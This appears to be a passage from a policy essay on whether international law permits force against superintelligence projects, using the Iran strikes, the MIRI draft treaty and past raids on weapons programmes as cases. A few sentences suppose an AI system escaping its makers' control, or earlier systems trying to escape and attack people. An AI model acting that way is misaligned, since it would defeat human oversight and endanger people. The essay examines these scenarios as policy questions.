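Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Under this ruling, arming rebels in another country is unlawful but does not entitle that country to use force in self-defence. The United States has long taken the wider view that any unlawful use of force can justify a forcible response. On either view, a state may use force in self-defence only if someone else has used force against it or is about to.

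A state that defends itself must also show that force was necessary, because peaceful means had failed or could not work, and that it used no more force than it needed to end the attack and prevent another. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice held that necessity is a strict and objective test, so a government's sincere belief that it had to act is not enough.

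Many states accept that a country may use force in self-defence just before it is attacked. The usual test comes from the *Caroline* incident of December 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

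Under a wider reading of imminence, an attack counts as imminent once the defender has reached its last chance to act against it. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, sets out this reading in Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*. He notes that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations rejected a test based only on timing and asked whether waiting would leave a state unable to defend itself once the attack began. In 2016 the Obama administration published similar factors, including the probability of an attack, its likely scale and the chance of a later opportunity to stop it with less harm.

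Suppose a government has decided to attack its neighbour in two months, and tomorrow it will move its missiles into tunnels that no bomb can reach. The wider reading allows the neighbour to strike today, while a literal *Caroline* test requires it to wait. But if the government is only building missiles and has not decided to use them, neither reading permits a strike, because the Tallinn experts still required the attacker to be clearly committed to attacking.

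Most international lawyers consider preventive force, meaning force against a danger that may never become an attack, unlawful. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. The United States found no evidence that Iraq had planned an attack, and said that a state's capacity to destroy another was not a sufficient basis for defensive force. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes this position in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*.

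### The legal dispute over Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a much larger war on 28 February 2026. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest American justification on 21 April in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). Lewis and Zengerle reported that the department posted it on its website but, unusually, did not send it to the media.

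Rubinstein argues that the United States was continuing an existing conflict, so it did not need a new justification. Iran and the armed groups it supports had attacked American forces for years, and Iran had fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024. He holds that an armed conflict ends only when the fighting has stopped with some stability and permanence, and that the June 2025 ceasefire was a pause for negotiations, which failed. While the conflict lasted, he argues, the United States did not have to show again that an attack was imminent or that its response was necessary and proportionate. He also argues that it was defending Israel at Israel's request, which Article 51 permits as collective self-defence. He adds that the war would be necessary and proportionate anyway, because of the scale of the Iranian threat.

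Finucane (2026), in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, had already argued that an earlier American letter to the Security Council identified no legal basis for the attack, and he finds the April memorandum no better. President Trump had declared an "Official END" to the war in June 2025, and that October the State Department listed it among the wars he had ended. More importantly, Finucane argues, Rubinstein confuses two bodies of law. The definition of an armed conflict determines when the Geneva Conventions protect soldiers and civilians, not who may lawfully resort to force. The capture of a single soldier can be enough to start an armed conflict. Russia was already in one with Ukraine before February 2022, but that did not make the full-scale invasion legal.

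Rubinstein's main authority, a 2016 speech by an earlier legal adviser, also does not fully support his argument. The adviser was discussing armed groups, assumed that the first use of force had been lawful, and waived only the need to reassess whether an attack was imminent. The memorandum identifies no Iranian attack on either country after June 2025. Finucane adds that Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024 followed Israeli strikes on Iranian and allied targets. He also disputes that the war was necessary, because Omani mediators had expected talks to continue the following week.

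The critics have the better argument about 2026. If an old conflict removed the need for a justification, any two states with a history of clashes could resume fighting whenever it suited them.

Some scholars defend the strikes. Dunlap relies partly on the "accumulation of events" doctrine, under which a series of smaller attacks can together amount to an armed attack. He also thinks Iran met the wider test of imminence, citing US secretary of state Marco Rubio's statement that within about 18 months Iran would have had too many missiles and drones for anyone to stop it. Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' senior military lawyer, argues in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* that lawyers focus too much on single attacks rather than the whole conflict. But he would apply necessity and proportionality throughout a war, and he concedes that America's unclear and changing aims are the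 weakest part of its case.

The legal case for striking Iran was stronger in 2025 than in 2026. In *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026), the Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen explain that they had regarded Israel's June 2025 operation as defence against continuing attacks by groups Iran supported. They found the 2026 operation harder to justify because ceasefires had sharply reduced the fighting and the first strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme. By that reasoning, a successful strike weakens the legal case for another until the target rebuilds.

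Governments criticized the war less harshly than lawyers did. Canada and Australia quickly expressed support, although Canada's prime minister later called the war inconsistent with international law. Germany's chancellor said it was not the time to lecture allies. Spain and Italy called the war unlawful, and China and Russia condemned it. The sympathy some governments showed is poor evidence that the law has changed, because few of them claimed that the strikes were legal. The war's legality still mattered in practice, because if it was aggression, other states had a duty not to assist it. D'Alessandra notes that many American allies refused to let attacks start from bases on their territory.

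A coalition that attacked an AI laboratory could seldom use Rubinstein's main argument, because it would usually have no earlier conflict with the host country to continue. It would have to argue instead that the threat was imminent.

### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty, in the version for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out a case for force. The parties would recognise that developing superintelligence anywhere threatens all of them, and that self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter may therefore require pre-emptive action. Any party could then take Protective Actions on credible evidence, and the parties would agree not to treat these as aggression. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers the text as an illustration and acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

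Whether superintelligence would threaten everyone is a question of fact. States that ratify the treaty settle that question among themselves, so a party could hardly claim later that its own secret project was harmless. A non-party has made no such concession and could point to the many experts who doubt the danger. A state that attacked it would have to prove that the danger was real.

Even a proven danger is not necessarily an armed attack. In 1986 the Chernobyl reactor spread radioactive fallout across Europe, and no government treated the accident as an attack by the Soviet Union. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control could be far worse, but its makers would not have used force against anyone. This would be different if a government meant to use the system as a weapon, or if the system had begun to attack. Since 2001 more states have accepted that they may defend themselves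 against armed groups abroad when the host government cannot or will not stop them. Lawyers could extend that reasoning to a hostile AI, but this would help only once such a system existed.

The drafters' best argument relies on the last window of opportunity. If a finished superintelligence were certain to attack and impossible to resist, the last chance for defence would come before anyone finished it. Rubinstein argues much the same about nuclear weapons in a footnote to the State Department's memorandum, saying that the last effective opportunity to defend a population comes before Iran obtains the bomb. But he could cite decades of Iranian threats to destroy Israel as evidence of intent, and nobody can offer such evidence for a machine that does not yet exist.

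Article XII also requires the wrong event to be imminent. It permits action against a state that "imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at" superintelligence, even if no attack is imminent. Those activities can include breaking the rules on declaring chip clusters, years before anyone could build a dangerous system. A claim of self-defence would be hopeless against a training run just above 10²⁴ FLOP, since companies already sell stronger models. It would be much more plausible if a government refused to halt a far larger run that was days from completion, after earlier versions of the system had tried to escape and attack people. Even then, most lawyers would probably want evidence of a coming attack as well as of a terrible risk.

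The parties cannot fill this gap by authorising each other to use force. The Charter prevails over other treaties, so a new treaty cannot add another exception to its ban on force. MIRI describes the report version more cautiously, as acknowledging a right to conduct narrow, targeted operations when other methods are ineffective. This wording is consistent with the Charter if the right already exists under Article 51, but it can't create that right.

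The parties also cannot decide for everyone else what counts as aggression. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition includes bombing another state's territory and rules out any political, economic or military justification for aggression. Parties can promise not to retaliate against one another for Protective Actions. That promise might prevent a wider war, but it would not bind the Security Council, a court or a non-party. General international law also forbids states to assist aggression, so parties would have to read their duty to assist or not impede "reasonable measures" against non-parties as covering only lawful measures.

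The safeguards in Article XII are better than its legal theory. Except in emergencies, a party must try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before it uses force. It may not seek territory, resources or regime change. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop if the treaty's agency certifies that the dangerous work has ended. Having to state its aims would make it harder for a government to keep changing them, as the United States did over Iran. But the exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations" is very wide, because a large cluster can pass the training limit in about a day.

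### Consent to force in advance

Consent is another possible legal basis. Foreign troops invited by a government do not violate the ban on force while they stay within the terms of the invitation. The International Law Commission accepts that states can consent in advance to acts that would otherwise be unlawful. It is much less clear whether a treaty signed years ago still counts as consent when the current government objects.

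The African Union's founding treaty comes closest to a working example. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if its assembly of heads of state decides to do so. The Union has never used this right. In December 2015, during political violence in Burundi, the Union's security body approved a force of 5,000 and threatened to recommend intervention under Article 4(h) if Burundi refused the force. Burundi refused, and a month later the heads of state decided not to send the force without Burundi's agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether an Article 4(h) intervention would need the Security Council's approval, which Article 53 of the UN Charter requires for enforcement by regional organisations.

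Cyprus shows how a state can abuse advance consent. Under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence and constitution. Each reserved the right to "take action" if they could not agree on a joint response to a breach, with the sole aim of restoring the 1960 arrangements. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in July 1974, five days after a coup backed by the Greek junta. Its troops went on to occupy more than a third of the island and remain there. Cyprus had argued since the 1960s that "action" did not include force and that the clause would be void if it did, but no court has settled the question.

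Some lawyers hold that a state that consents to force in a treaty remains bound by that consent until it leaves the treaty. Others reply that bombing a state over its government's objections is still force against that state, even if an earlier government agreed to it by treaty. The record in Burundi and Cyprus supports the second view, or at least shows that other governments have little trust in the first. Article XII would be harder to defend than Article 4(h) because it lets a single party act on its own reading of the evidence, while the African Union requires a collective decision.

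If a court found that Article XII authorised aggression, the treaty would conflict with a peremptory norm. The whole treaty, including its compute limits and inspections, would then be void, because Article 44 of the Vienna Convention does not allow the parties to remove only the offending clause. A court would try to avoid that result, since the International Law Commission recommends reading treaties consistently with peremptory norms wherever possible. The drafters could make it easier to avoid by requiring every Protective Action to comply with the UN Charter, or by moving the provisions on Protective Actions into a separate agreement.

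Advance consent is much safer for measures that do not involve force. Scher and colleagues suggest equipping chips with a mechanism that would let the Executive Council disable them remotely if it could not verify compliance. A state that accepted this on joining would have agreed to a technical condition of owning the chips, just as it might agree to inspectors' seals and cameras. The treaty could also let inspectors cut a site's power, and neither measure would require attacking a state that had withdrawn its consent.

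States outside the treaty have not consented to any of this, and other states cannot consent for them. Scher and colleagues say that one reason to join is the ability to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states." To a country outside the treaty, that sounds like a threat. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that threatening to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful.

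### The three test cases

| | Security Council authorisation | Self-defence | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small state that never joins** | Possible if no permanent member objects | Only against an actual or imminent armed attack | None, unless its government asks for help |
| **Party that cheats in secret** | Possible, unless a permanent member protects it | The same test; the breach alone is not enough | Strong for remote shutdown, doubtful for air strikes |
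| **Great power that leaves** | Blocked if it has a veto | The same test, with a high risk of nuclear war | Weak once it has left |

The small state has the best legal protection of the three. It may still cooperate if the project belongs to a foreign company that has ignored the state's laws. Its government could then invite foreign police or soldiers to shut the site down, and they would need no other legal basis.

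If a government has hidden a banned site, expelled inspectors and ignored an order to stop, its conduct helps to show that peaceful measures have failed. A state that uses force against it can then more easily argue that force was necessary, but would still have to show that there was an actual or imminent armed attack.

The great power presents a different problem. Article XV in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* keeps Protective Actions available against a state that has withdrawn, so joining the treaty would in effect mean consenting permanently to attacks. Permanent consent is harder to defend than consent that lasts only as long as membership. If the strike were unlawful, the great power could lawfully respond in self-defence, and its allies could join in.

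### A data centre that serves hospitals and banks

A state with a lawful reason to use force must still choose lawful targets. The law of armed conflict applies equally to both sides, regardless of which had the legal right to use force. It allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage.

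This test is a poor fit for a ban on superintelligence, because a company's data centre may be extremely dangerous and yet contribute nothing to any army's operations. A laboratory that builds AI for its country's armed forces would be a much clearer target. An attacker could argue that a future superintelligence would itself be a military capability, but that argument would weaken the more the attacker relied on the risk of an accident to justify the attack.

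Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that in March 2026, during the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Some banks in the Emirates reported outages. American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. Iran claimed that the Amazon sites supported enemy military and intelligence work, but Moffet and Travers found no public evidence for this and consider the Iranian attacks probable war crimes. They have too little information to judge the strikes on Tehran.

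Suppose one building contains both a forbidden training cluster for a military laboratory and servers that hold patient records and process payments. The military use can make the building a target, but the attacker has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the concrete and direct military advantage. That harm should include the deaths of patients whose doctors lost access to their records, as well as harm to people inside the building. Lost payments are harder to weigh, though a long outage could stop people from buying food and medicine. If the cluster occupies a separate hall, or the attacker can cut its power without affecting the rest, bombing the whole building would be unlawful, because the attacker must choose the feasible method that does the least harm to civilians.

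Moffet and Travers conclude that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centres. That is right for ordinary commercial sites but too broad for a site that an army uses heavily and civilians hardly use. The legal test for proportionality counts only the concrete and direct military advantage of a particular strike. Weighing civilian deaths against human extinction therefore overstates the case for attacking a superintelligence project, since almost any number of deaths would then look proportionate. Delaying such a project by a few months may be worth less than its opponents hope.

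Under Article XII, parties should minimise civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is weaker than existing law, which forbids an attack with excessive civilian harm even if the mission requires it. The draft's hardware rules are more useful because they discourage parties from putting AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers. Moffet and Travers likewise want states to keep military and civilian data centres apart. Separation would simplify inspections in peacetime. If inspections failed and a state attacked the AI chips, it would also spare the computers that hospitals rely on.

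### Whether the law should change

The case for changing the law begins with dangers from which a state could not recover. A state that waits for an ordinary invasion can still fight back, call on allies and regain its territory, but it could do none of this after losing to a superintelligence. A single veto can also prevent the Security Council from acting. Shany and Cohen see signs that some governments are reviving the nineteenth-century idea of a right to self-preservation, which overrode other legal duties when a state's survival was at stake. The International Court of Justice left a little room for such ideas in 1996, when it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence. The law has also adapted to new threats before, as it did to terrorism after 2001.

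Shany and Cohen themselves consider a right to self-preservation highly problematic because any state could abuse it. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, makes the same objection in *Why US attacks on Iran violate international law?*, arguing that allowing force against potential threats would let each state wage preventive war on its own judgment. He has an obvious interest in the argument because his country was the one attacked, but it is sound. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general reached a similar conclusion, that "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

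If the law allowed any state to attack a project that it sincerely believed could end humanity, the United States would be affected first, because AI companies there openly pursue superintelligence. China, Russia or North Korea could immediately claim a right to bomb data centres in Texas. The United States would regard that as an act of war, and the resulting conflict might kill millions before anyone learned whether the feared system was possible. The evidence for an attack could also be wrong, as it was in 2003, when the weapons cited to justify invading Iraq did not exist.

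This objection rules out a general right of preventive force, but it leaves room for an exception for collective action. In a reply to Shany and Cohen, which Watkin summarises, Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton argue that states with a convincing case can take it to the Security Council or the General Assembly. Watkin answers that the UN has failed to deal with Iran or reform itself. The Assembly can recommend action when a veto blocks the Council, but most lawyers doubt that its recommendation can make an otherwise unlawful attack legal.

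When a ban took effect, the Security Council could instead find under Article 39 that any superintelligence project threatens the peace, and authorise force in advance under Article 42, on the condition that an independent body confirms a defined violation. This would cover states that had not joined the ban and would require no new doctrine of self-defence. The five permanent members would have to give up their vetoes over later cases, including cases against themselves. They might accept that for cases against small states but refuse it for cases against each other, and then there would still be no reliable legal way to authorise force against a great power.

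## What happened when force was used against weapons programmes

Governments have repeatedly attacked foreign weapons programmes since 1981, mostly without the Security Council's permission. The damage from these attacks and the targets' reactions are the best evidence available on whether strikes could enforce a ban on superintelligence.

| Target | Attackers | Legal ground they gave | What they hit |
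|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Self-defence | The Osirak research reactor |
| Iraq, 1991 | American-led coalition | Security Council authorisation to free Kuwait | The army, its supplies and known weapons sites |
| Iraq, 1998 | United States and Britain | Earlier Council resolutions | About 100 military, government and industrial sites |
| Iraq, 2003 | United States, Britain and allies | Earlier Council resolutions | The whole country, to overthrow its government |
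| Syria, 2007 | Israel | None, since Israel did not admit the raid until 2018 | A secret reactor |
| Syria, 2017 | United States | A need to deter chemical attacks, with no detailed legal argument | An air base |
| Syria, 2018 | United States, Britain and France | Humanitarian necessity, in Britain's case | Three suspected chemical weapons sites |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Self-defence | Enrichment and uranium-processing plants, military sites |
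| Iran, 2026 | United States and Israel | Self-defence | Military targets and some nuclear sites |

### Osirak and the secret programme that followed

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was supplying to Iraq, before it started up. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq wanted the reactor's plutonium for bombs. The Security Council condemned the raid, declared that Iraq had a right to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear sites to the IAEA. Israel paid nothing and kept the sites closed. The United States voted for the resolution, but the only real penalty it imposed on Israel was to delay some deliveries of fighter aircraft for a few months.

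Israel's raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor achieved its immediate aim, since France never rebuilt the reactor. Scholars disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. In *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter argues that Israel gained little, because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium and French technicians and international inspectors could have noticed an attempt.

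*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi documents and interviews with scientists from the programme. She found that before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no dedicated weapons programme. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret one and released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to run it. Jafar's team had no reactor for making plutonium, so it tried to enrich uranium instead, which was slower and more difficult. It first used huge electromagnets. The programme wasted a great deal, but ten years after the raid Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

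Critics of the raid often quote Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, who said that the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza is a poor witness, because he also claimed before the 2003 war that Iraq was again close to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is much better, and it suggests that the raid involved a trade-off rather than being a plain failure.

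Suppose, for illustration, that without a raid a government has a 30% chance of deciding to build a bomb, which would take it five years. After a raid the chance rises to 90%, but the harder route takes ten years. The raid then cuts the risk of a bomb from 30% to zero between the fifth and tenth years, but triples it from the tenth year on. It is therefore worthwhile only if something else stops the programme in the meantime. In Iraq, defeat in the war that followed Saddam's 1990 invasion of Kuwait stopped the programme.

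The 30% may be too low for Saddam. Hal Brands and David Palkki studied recordings and papers that American forces captured in 2003, and found that before the raid he had talked about nuclear weapons as cover for a conventional war against Israel. If he would have ordered a bomb anyway, Israel's raid did less harm than Braut-Hegghammer's account suggests.

### Bombers and inspectors in Iraq

The 1991 Gulf War tested how well an air force could find a hidden weapons programme. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), commissioned by the US Air Force, reported that the coalition began the war with two nuclear targets on its list. After the war, inspectors found more than twenty sites involved in Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The coalition also did not bomb Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory, because nobody in the coalition knew what it was.

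The Security Council sent inspectors to supervise the disarmament that the ceasefire required. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the enrichment magnets. In September 1991 Iraq held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they had found documents on bomb design. But Iraq was under sanctions and feared more bombing, and the inspectors kept working. They oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and in 1996 they had Al Hakam demolished.

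Inspectors thus removed far more of the arsenal than the bombing had. They could do so partly because the coalition had just defeated Iraq with more than half a million troops, an advantage few treaty enforcers could expect.

In December 1998 the chief inspector reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams. He withdrew them, and American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. Russia, China and France objected. American commanders claimed the bombing had set Iraq's missile work back by a year or two, but Iraq refused to readmit the inspectors for almost four years. Reports soon appeared that American intelligence had used the inspection mission to spy, which supported Iraq's excuse for refusing.

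During those years Western governments had to guess whether Iraq had rebuilt its arsenal. Britain and the United States guessed that it had, and by late 2002 they were massing troops in the region. Iraq let inspectors back in that November because of the threat, and they carried out more than 700 inspections. On 7 March 2003, thirteen days before the invasion began, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

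The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam had hoped to restart some of the work once sanctions ended. The war and the violence after it killed more than 100,000 civilians. The war also ended the IAEA's control over the dangerous material that Iraq did have. Iraq's interim government reported in 2004 that about 340 tonnes of high explosives, some of them under IAEA seal, had disappeared from a depot after the old government fell.

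### Syria's reactor and its nerve gas

On 6 September 2007, in a raid similar to the one on Osirak, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials later said that it housed a plutonium-producing reactor that North Korea had helped to build. Israel had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. He declined, partly because American intelligence had found no plant for extracting the plutonium and so could not confirm a weapons programme.

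Syria did not retaliate, and most governments kept quiet. Israel had deliberately said nothing, which let Bashar al-Assad avoid public humiliation. Syria then cleared the rubble and put up another building. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found traces of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

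The raid on Syria's reactor is the strongest case for a preventive strike. Nobody has found evidence that Syria built another reactor, and Islamic State captured the surrounding region in 2014, when it could have seized a reactor left standing. But the raid left inspectors with little to examine, and Assad's government never explained the site, so questions remained after his rule ended. In *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), a statement to the IAEA's board in September 2026, Britain praised the new Syrian government for helping to resolve nuclear issues that had been open for fifteen years.

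Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons after the United States threatened to bomb it. In August 2013 Syrian forces fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a suburban area of Damascus, killing more than 1,400 people according to the US government. Barack Obama prepared to bomb Syria, but after the British parliament voted against taking part, he asked Congress to vote first. Russia then persuaded Assad to disarm, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. By June 2014 about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country under international supervision. Bombing could hardly have removed that much, and it might have released some of the gas.

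The disarmament was large but incomplete. Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, and Donald Trump had 59 cruise missiles fired at the air base used for the attack. Syrian aircraft were flying from the base again within about a day. A year later, after a chlorine attack in Douma, American, British and French forces fired 105 missiles at three sites. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after that. The second strike may have deterred Assad, but by then he was winning the war and had less use for the gas.

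The threat of force brought inspectors into Syria, but neither the threat nor the missile strikes forced Assad's government to disclose its full programme. Inspectors gained broad access only when Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW has since identified more than 100 suspected sites, far more than his government had declared.

### Iran in June 2025

Iran was already expanding its nuclear programme in response to pressure before anyone bombed it. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. When the IAEA's board criticised Iran in November 2024, Iran responded by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly output of 60% enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

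On 31 May 2025 the IAEA presented clear evidence that Iran had violated its inspection commitments, but no evidence that it was running a secret nuclear programme at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The violations concerned undeclared material and work at several sites. On 12 June the agency's board ruled, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

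Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later pointed out that the attack came less than 24 hours after the ruling. In a letter to board members' governments, he questioned whether the agency was giving political cover to Iran's enemies, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. The ruling did not cause the attack, since Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations the previous November. Still, a government that wants to avoid a war may now hesitate to vote for such a ruling, even when the evidence is good.

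The United States joined the war on 22 June, when its bombers dropped fourteen 13-tonne bombs on the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the twelve days of fighting and, near the end, at an American air base in Qatar. More than 1,000 people died in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

The June 2025 attacks on Iran damaged seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that they had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at those plants, as reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Trump's officials put the delay to Iran's nuclear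 programme at about two years, while a leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at a few months.

### The missing uranium

These estimates differ so much partly because of Iran's enriched uranium. Before the attacks, Iran had enriched 440.9 kilograms to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the IAEA estimated the rest from the plants' past output. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach the 90% typical of weapons. A few hundred advanced centrifuges, 1% or 2% of the number the strikes knocked out, could finish the work for one bomb within weeks.

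As the attacks began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, according to the Arms Control Association's study of safeguards. Iran has never explained these measures. In December 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought that all the 60% uranium was still at the bombed sites, and he had seen no satellite evidence of new enrichment, according to the Israeli think tank INSS (2025). If he was right, the strikes stopped Iran's enrichment for at least six months. But inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, and none has done so since the attacks.

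The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. The European powers restored UN sanctions later that month, and the board passed another resolution criticising Iran on 20 November. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day, having taken no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

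Iran did let inspectors into undamaged facilities during these months. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported on the eve of the 2026 war that inspectors had visited each one at least once, except a power plant under construction. They could see the bombed sites only in satellite images. In early February the agency asked Iran for access, saying that vehicles were regularly coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Iran answered that war and threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

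The strikes also gave Iran reasons to build deeper underground. The Institute for Science and International Security has observed continued work at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. In its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, it calls the complex a potential site for rebuilding the centrifuge programme. Iran might never rebuild the programme there, but if it did, the new one would be harder to bomb than the old one.

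### The war since February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian negotiators were still talking and Grossi was advising on verification. This time Britain, France and Germany told the board in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026) that they had taken no part in the attack.

The IAEA's fuller report in June confirms that the new attacks hit "the sites of some nuclear facilities", a point on which press accounts conflict. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* says that nuclear sites were struck again, while Dawn's *No damage to facilities containing nuclear material in Iran* (2026) says that the IAEA reported no such damage in the first week. According to the June report, the attacks damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment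 plant at Natanz, along with other buildings there that had no nuclear function. Satellite images also showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, and severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, which the agency does not count as a nuclear facility.

Iran reported other attacks that the agency's June report does not confirm, including one on a uranium ore processing plant at Ardakan, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026). In July Iran said American strikes had targeted the construction site of a power plant at Darkhovin, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026). The attackers hit nuclear sites in 2026, but the confirmed damage to the nuclear programme was much lighter than in 2025.

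The war had killed at least 8,000 people by the time of The New Arab's report, and it had also damaged infrastructure in other countries. According to the IAEA (2026), a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May, and the plant had to use diesel generators. Radiation levels stayed normal.

Yet after three months of a war meant to stop an Iranian bomb, the IAEA made no major changes to its assessment of the programme, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. Grossi told the board in June that his inspectors had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, meaning they can no longer connect what they measured before the war with what is there now. Even if Iran readmits them, they will have to rebuild their account of the uranium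 from Iranian records and whatever they can recover from the tunnels.

Fighting has resumed several times since a ceasefire in April. In September, the same week the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

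On 13 November the agency told its members it was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant its inspectors had meant to visit on the first day of the 2025 war. Seventeen months after the planned visit, it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran said inspections could not resume while the United States kept threatening to attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep its work confidential, according to The Insider's *AP*.

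When the IAEA board met on 18 November, Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back. American aircraft had struck an Iranian missile site on Qeshm Island the day before, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). JNS also repeats a claim that inspectors have been in Iran only once since June 2025, to visit Bushehr in September 2026, but the IAEA's report records an earlier visit to the plant in June.

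On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving the NPT and to revise its defence doctrine, The Insider reports. Iran has not left the treaty, and no one has shown that it has decided to build a bomb. Destroying most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium was a real achievement, but the attacks also left inspectors unable to monitor enough uranium for up to ten bombs and gave Iranians who want a bomb a stronger argument.

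### When governments decided not to attack

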